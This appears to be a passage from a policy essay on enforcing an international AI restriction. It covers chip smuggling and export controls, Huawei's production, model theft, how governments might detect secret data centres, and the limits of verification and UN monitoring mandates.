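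The AI chip market looks favourable on the first of these counts, since a few allied countries control nearly all the best supply, but worse on the second. Supporters of selling American chips to China have argued that refusing would leave the market to Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. A French official in 1975 could have defended the Pakistani contract in the same way. If Huawei begins to export in large numbers, American officials will hear this argument about other buyers too, and a country that rejects an AI restriction could ask both Huawei and American sellers for better terms.

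### How many restricted chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the best available test of how well denial works. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In their treaty proposal later that year, Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled in so far. These ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

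Prosecutors have since brought several large cases. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reported that prosecutors accused four people in November 2025 of sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China. The article's conclusion that the smuggling had "effectively come to an end" was much too optimistic. The following month, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over at least \$160 million of Nvidia chips.

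In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered \$2.5 billion of servers and that at least \$510 million of them went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro was not charged and says it is cooperating. Hart's *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026) reports that another indictment alleges the diversion of more than \$300 million of servers. It also mentions the conviction of a Super Micro contractor, though a court record would be better evidence. In December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) listed five American prosecutions. Records from one of them describe an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

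The three largest amounts add up to about \$970 million. At the 2025 price of roughly \$31,000 per H100, that would buy at most 31,000 chips, and fewer in practice because servers contain other expensive parts. Even 31,000 chips is less than a quarter of CNAS's middle estimate for one year. Either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimate is too high, and we can't tell which from the cases alone. But a single scheme can be large enough to matter. The \$510 million in the Super Micro case would buy up to 16,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about six months.

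### Licensed sales and transit countries

On the day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). The H200 does about as many operations per second as the H100 and has more memory. A rule published in January 2026 set up case-by-case licences and capped China's purchases at half the number sold to American customers.

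Licensed sales could be far larger than smuggling. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, about fourteen times CNAS's middle estimate of a year's smuggling. The orders did not quickly lead to deliveries. AP found that Nvidia had included no Chinese sales in the forecast it published in late February, and Maruccia reports that Beijing had allegedly told its technology companies to use local chips instead. Still, a supplier country that reverses its policy can let through as many chips in one year as smugglers would deliver in a decade. A policy of denial meant to last for decades would have to survive many changes of government.

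Countries along the smuggling route can help enforce the restrictions or ignore violations. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about \$390 million, and Malaysia began requiring permits that July to export or pass on American AI chips. The US government evidently thought this was not enough. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The rule has an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes.

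The same rule covers remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over five weeks, so the American threshold is roughly right for a strict AI agreement. Data centres that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

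According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or resold them to companies in Southeast Asia. None of this was necessarily illegal. An AI restriction would have to specify whether a chip's location, owner or user determines which government is responsible for it.

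### Chips that China makes itself

An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each does about 80% as many operations a second as an H100. If Huawei met its target, one year's output would equal about 480,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in two months. So China could, in principle, train a frontier model without foreign chips.

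If China had to rely on Huawei, it would have far fewer AI chips than the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in late 2025 that the chips Huawei produced that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and he expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved. Some of Huawei's output also came from abroad. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei, enough for about a million of its 910C chips. Estimates that count finished chips therefore exaggerate what Chinese factories could do alone. Huawei doesn't publish its production figures, so its output in 2026 is uncertain.

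Other countries may need longer to learn to make advanced chips than to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that a small, competent team could build a basic centrifuge with modest resources, so supply controls would not stop a determined country for long. Nobody has made a convincing case that the same is true of the machines that print advanced chips. ASML took about two decades to develop its best ones, and China has not yet replaced them despite enormous budgets and thousands of engineers. India's first large chip factories will make much older types of chips. Most countries outside a restriction are probably more than a decade away from making advanced chips themselves, though Chinese help could speed them up.

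### What chip controls do not reach

Export rules cannot recover open-weight models that are already on computers around the world, and the best of these are only about half a year behind the leading closed models. A country that stole the trained parameters of a frontier model could catch up fully without doing the training run itself.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies, and that this gives it more extensive access to them than the American government has. He offers no evidence, though secrecy would explain the lack of any. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes treating the companies' security as a government responsibility rather than leaving it to private business decisions. This would be useful with or without a treaty, because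 any country with a good intelligence service could otherwise obtain the models that a poorly protected company trains.

A shortage of chips would still limit a government that stole a model. With 1% of the leader's chips, it could run only about 1% as many copies of the model, so an AI research programme that depended on running millions of copies would be far smaller. The shortage would also slow any further large training runs to improve the model. But neither limit matters much for uses that need only a few copies, such as breaking into a particular network.

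Knowledge also moves with people. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2017 and helped it make much more advanced chips. Governments can restrict this to some extent. Since 2022, American rules have barred US citizens and residents from helping China's most advanced chip factories without a licence, and many left their jobs. AI research is harder to contain because much of it is already public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive, even with access to far less computing power". Once one of them publishes a method that needs fewer chips, researchers in every country can use it.

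Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would try to monitor AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Members could interview them and track where they work. The group is small enough to watch, but this would mean monitoring people who had done nothing wrong, and a government outside the agreement could hire them or train its own researchers.

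### How a secret data centre might be noticed

An H100 uses about 700 watts, a little over half the average draw of an American home. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. A site of that size has its own electrical substation, gives off a lot of heat, and takes hundreds of people to build. Scher and colleagues think satellites would be very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no real use at 100. They suggest inspectors also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity and could hide a data centre.

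The plan relies on sales records, interviews, inspections and informants to find clusters too small for satellites to see. It would register every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day of the agreement, above 1,000 by the tenth day, above 100 by the hundredth, and above 16 within two years. At 40% efficiency, 1,000 H100s need 29 days to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling and 100 need about 290 days, so this schedule would be quick enough if it worked. However, the plan assumes that each government searches its own territory with its own police. In a non-participating state, the members would have only satellites, suppliers' sales records, intercepted communications and spies.

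Intelligence services have found secret nuclear sites, but slowly. American officials believe that Syria began building its reactor in about 2001, but they did not get convincing evidence until 2007. Iran had been working on its underground enrichment plant at Fordow for about three years when Western leaders exposed it in 2009, though their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Developers have built a large AI data centre in about four months. If intelligence services took as long to find a secret data centre as they took to find those two sites, they would find it long after it had finished its work.

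Governments would probably detect a secret data centre more easily than they detected Syria's secret reactor. Commercial satellites now photograph most places far more often than in 2001, and a large data centre needs power continuously, whereas the Syrian reactor had not yet started operating. The research group Epoch AI has published an estimate of the number of chips at a Chinese site without access to a government's secret sources. But a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, argues that nuclear material is much easier to track than the parts of an AI system. Satellite images can reveal a building full of chips, but not what the chips are computing.

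Whistleblowers might fill the gap. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5% chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

The draft treaty would increase that chance by offering asylum to informants and their families, and someone who feared superintelligence would have an unusually strong motive to come forward. But the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and a police state selects its staff for loyalty and watches them. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no defector revealed its scale until seventeen years after the 1972 convention.

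### What published estimates of detection cover

Scher and colleagues' rankings are judgements and give no probabilities. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) does offer some mathematics, for chips that inspectors can reach. Each chip would keep a record of what it had computed, and inspectors would examine a random sample. If a forbidden run uses a share $f$ of all registered chips, the chance that a sample of $n$ chips includes at least one of them is

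$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a country had a million registered chips and was secretly training a model on 3,000 of them, inspectors would need to examine about 1,000 chips at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 3,000, which is practical. If the same model needed only 300 chips, they would have to examine about 10,000. They would not find chips missing from the register, however many registered chips they examined.

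The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would put special monitoring hardware in each data centre. Both sides would also build and check a shared data centre, which could process confidential records without revealing them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to hide from on-site inspectors who could question staff and examine the hardware.

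Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, is less hopeful. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. MIRI likewise warns that today's chips may not be secure enough to resist tampering by a well-resourced state. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists assume on-site inspectors or hardware that does not exist yet, while Harris is talking about what governments could do now, with a rival that has much to hide. Neither side estimates the chance of finding an undeclared site in a country that admits no inspectors.

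### Smaller training runs are harder to find

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The table covers a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today, assuming a one-year run on H100s at 40% efficiency. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' ranking for the nearest cluster size.

| Years from now | H100s needed | Power needed | Usefulness of satellites |
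|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 110 MW | High |
| 2 | 8,800 | 12 MW | High |
| 4 | 980 | 1.4 MW | Some |
| 6 | 110 | 0.15 MW | None |

If the trend continued for six years, the project would fit in an ordinary office building. It may not continue that long, and an agreement that restricted research might slow it a good deal. Some abilities might also need a large amount of computation whatever the method. But the trend is a serious problem for any agreement that has to last, because chip records and satellites would gradually become insufficient for finding secret projects, and members would depend more on informants.

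Training spread over many sites could have a similar effect. MIRI presented a workshop paper in 2026 on whether such training undermines rules that rely on large, visible clusters. It needs fast connections between sites, or methods that make up for slow ones, so it is probably less efficient than training in one place. A project that lost half its efficiency this way would need twice as many chips, making its purchases easier for people tracking sales to notice.

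### Monitoring also needs permission

The UN Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to report on how well countries were enforcing sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew the panel's mandate for another year and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. It had recently been examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons.

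The sanctions stayed in force, since repealing them would have needed a vote that the United States could veto. Governments lost only the official body that recorded who was breaking them. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement that October, and it has published reports since. It lacks the UN's authority, however, and Russia and China can dismiss its findings as those of their rivals.

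A monitoring mandate can be worded so that a single veto is less likely to end it. The North Korea panel's mandate expired unless the Security Council voted to renew it, so one veto was enough to close the panel. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, UN sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule to restore the sanctions in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI agreement could let its monitors continue until a large majority voted to stop them, though a powerful member could still refuse them entry.

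Governments decide how much monitoring to accept partly on political grounds. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. *Proving the Negative* predicts that the problem will be worse with AI, because AI tools would let inspectors infer more secrets from what they were allowed to see. It also notes that a deal between Washington and Beijing would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services.

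Martin and Kelly are more hopeful that independent auditors could check limits on frontier AI. That is plausible for a company whose government orders it to open its records. A non-participating state has not given that order, so audits would do more to reassure members about one another than to reveal what an outsider was building.

Even a willing government may be unable to prove that it is complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then decide repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat. A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't convince a rival that they have stopped. In the model, detection also deters cheating less as human-level AI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. RAND therefore recommends setting up national chip registers, licences and audits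 now, and helping a rival that finds oversight expensive.

A coalition could do some monitoring without anyone's consent. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to track AI computing power, and that the United States strengthen controls on the machines that make chips. No country could veto either measure, although the controls would need Japanese and Dutch cooperation to be effective.

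### How long denial could hold a country back

Denying China chips has not prevented it from developing frontier AI. It has probably slowed China's progress, since Chinese companies have far fewer chips than they would like, but they are only about half a year behind the leaders. China had large companies, many skilled researchers and American models to learn from. A small country that refused to join a restriction would have fewer of all three, particularly if the leaders had stopped developing AI.

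In the earlier example based on Gan's assumptions, a country with about 120,000 H100-equivalents took 31 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped if it kept doubling its chips, and 87 months if it could get no more. Denying it any more chips would therefore delay it by about four and a half years.

Smuggling would reduce that. If the country obtained 10,000 H100s a year, the bottom of CNAS's range for China, the same assumptions give 77 months. If it obtained 140,000 a year, CNAS's middle estimate, they give 48 months, so denial would gain less than a year and a half. A small country has far less money and far fewer companies than China and could hardly smuggle as much, so 77 months is more realistic for most outsiders. The calculation leaves out worn-out chips, which would lengthen the delay. It also leaves out better training methods from abroad and stolen models, either of which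 could shorten the delay to almost nothing.

On this evidence, denying chips to a determined country can delay it by a few years. That could be long enough for a campaign of inducements and pressure like the one in South Korea to work, and it would be long enough for the country's government to change. But anyone who believes the halt must last for decades needs a plan other than better chip controls for what happens when the delay ends.

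### Measurements that would narrow the estimates

The size of the leak is the easiest to measure. Suppliers could randomly choose 1,000 of the chips they had sold to a country and ask an auditor to find each one. If 50 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. That range would be far narrower than CNAS's, and repeating the audit each year would show whether new rules and prosecutions made any difference. Engineers could also take apart a sample of new Huawei chips to find out how many still contain foreign components, which would give a better estimate of what China can make alone.

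A government could test detection by setting up 20 sites of various sizes in cooperating countries, without telling its analysts how many there were or where, and recording how long they took to find each one. It could include some warehouses and factories with similar power use to see how often the analysts raised false alarms. If they found 15 of the 20 sites within six months, the true detection rate for similar sites would probably be between 50% and 90%. Hostile governments would hide their sites more carefully, so the result would be an upper limit. A rate of 75% would be well above the 32% that is enough to deter cheating in Gan's illustrative case, but analysts would still miss one site in four.
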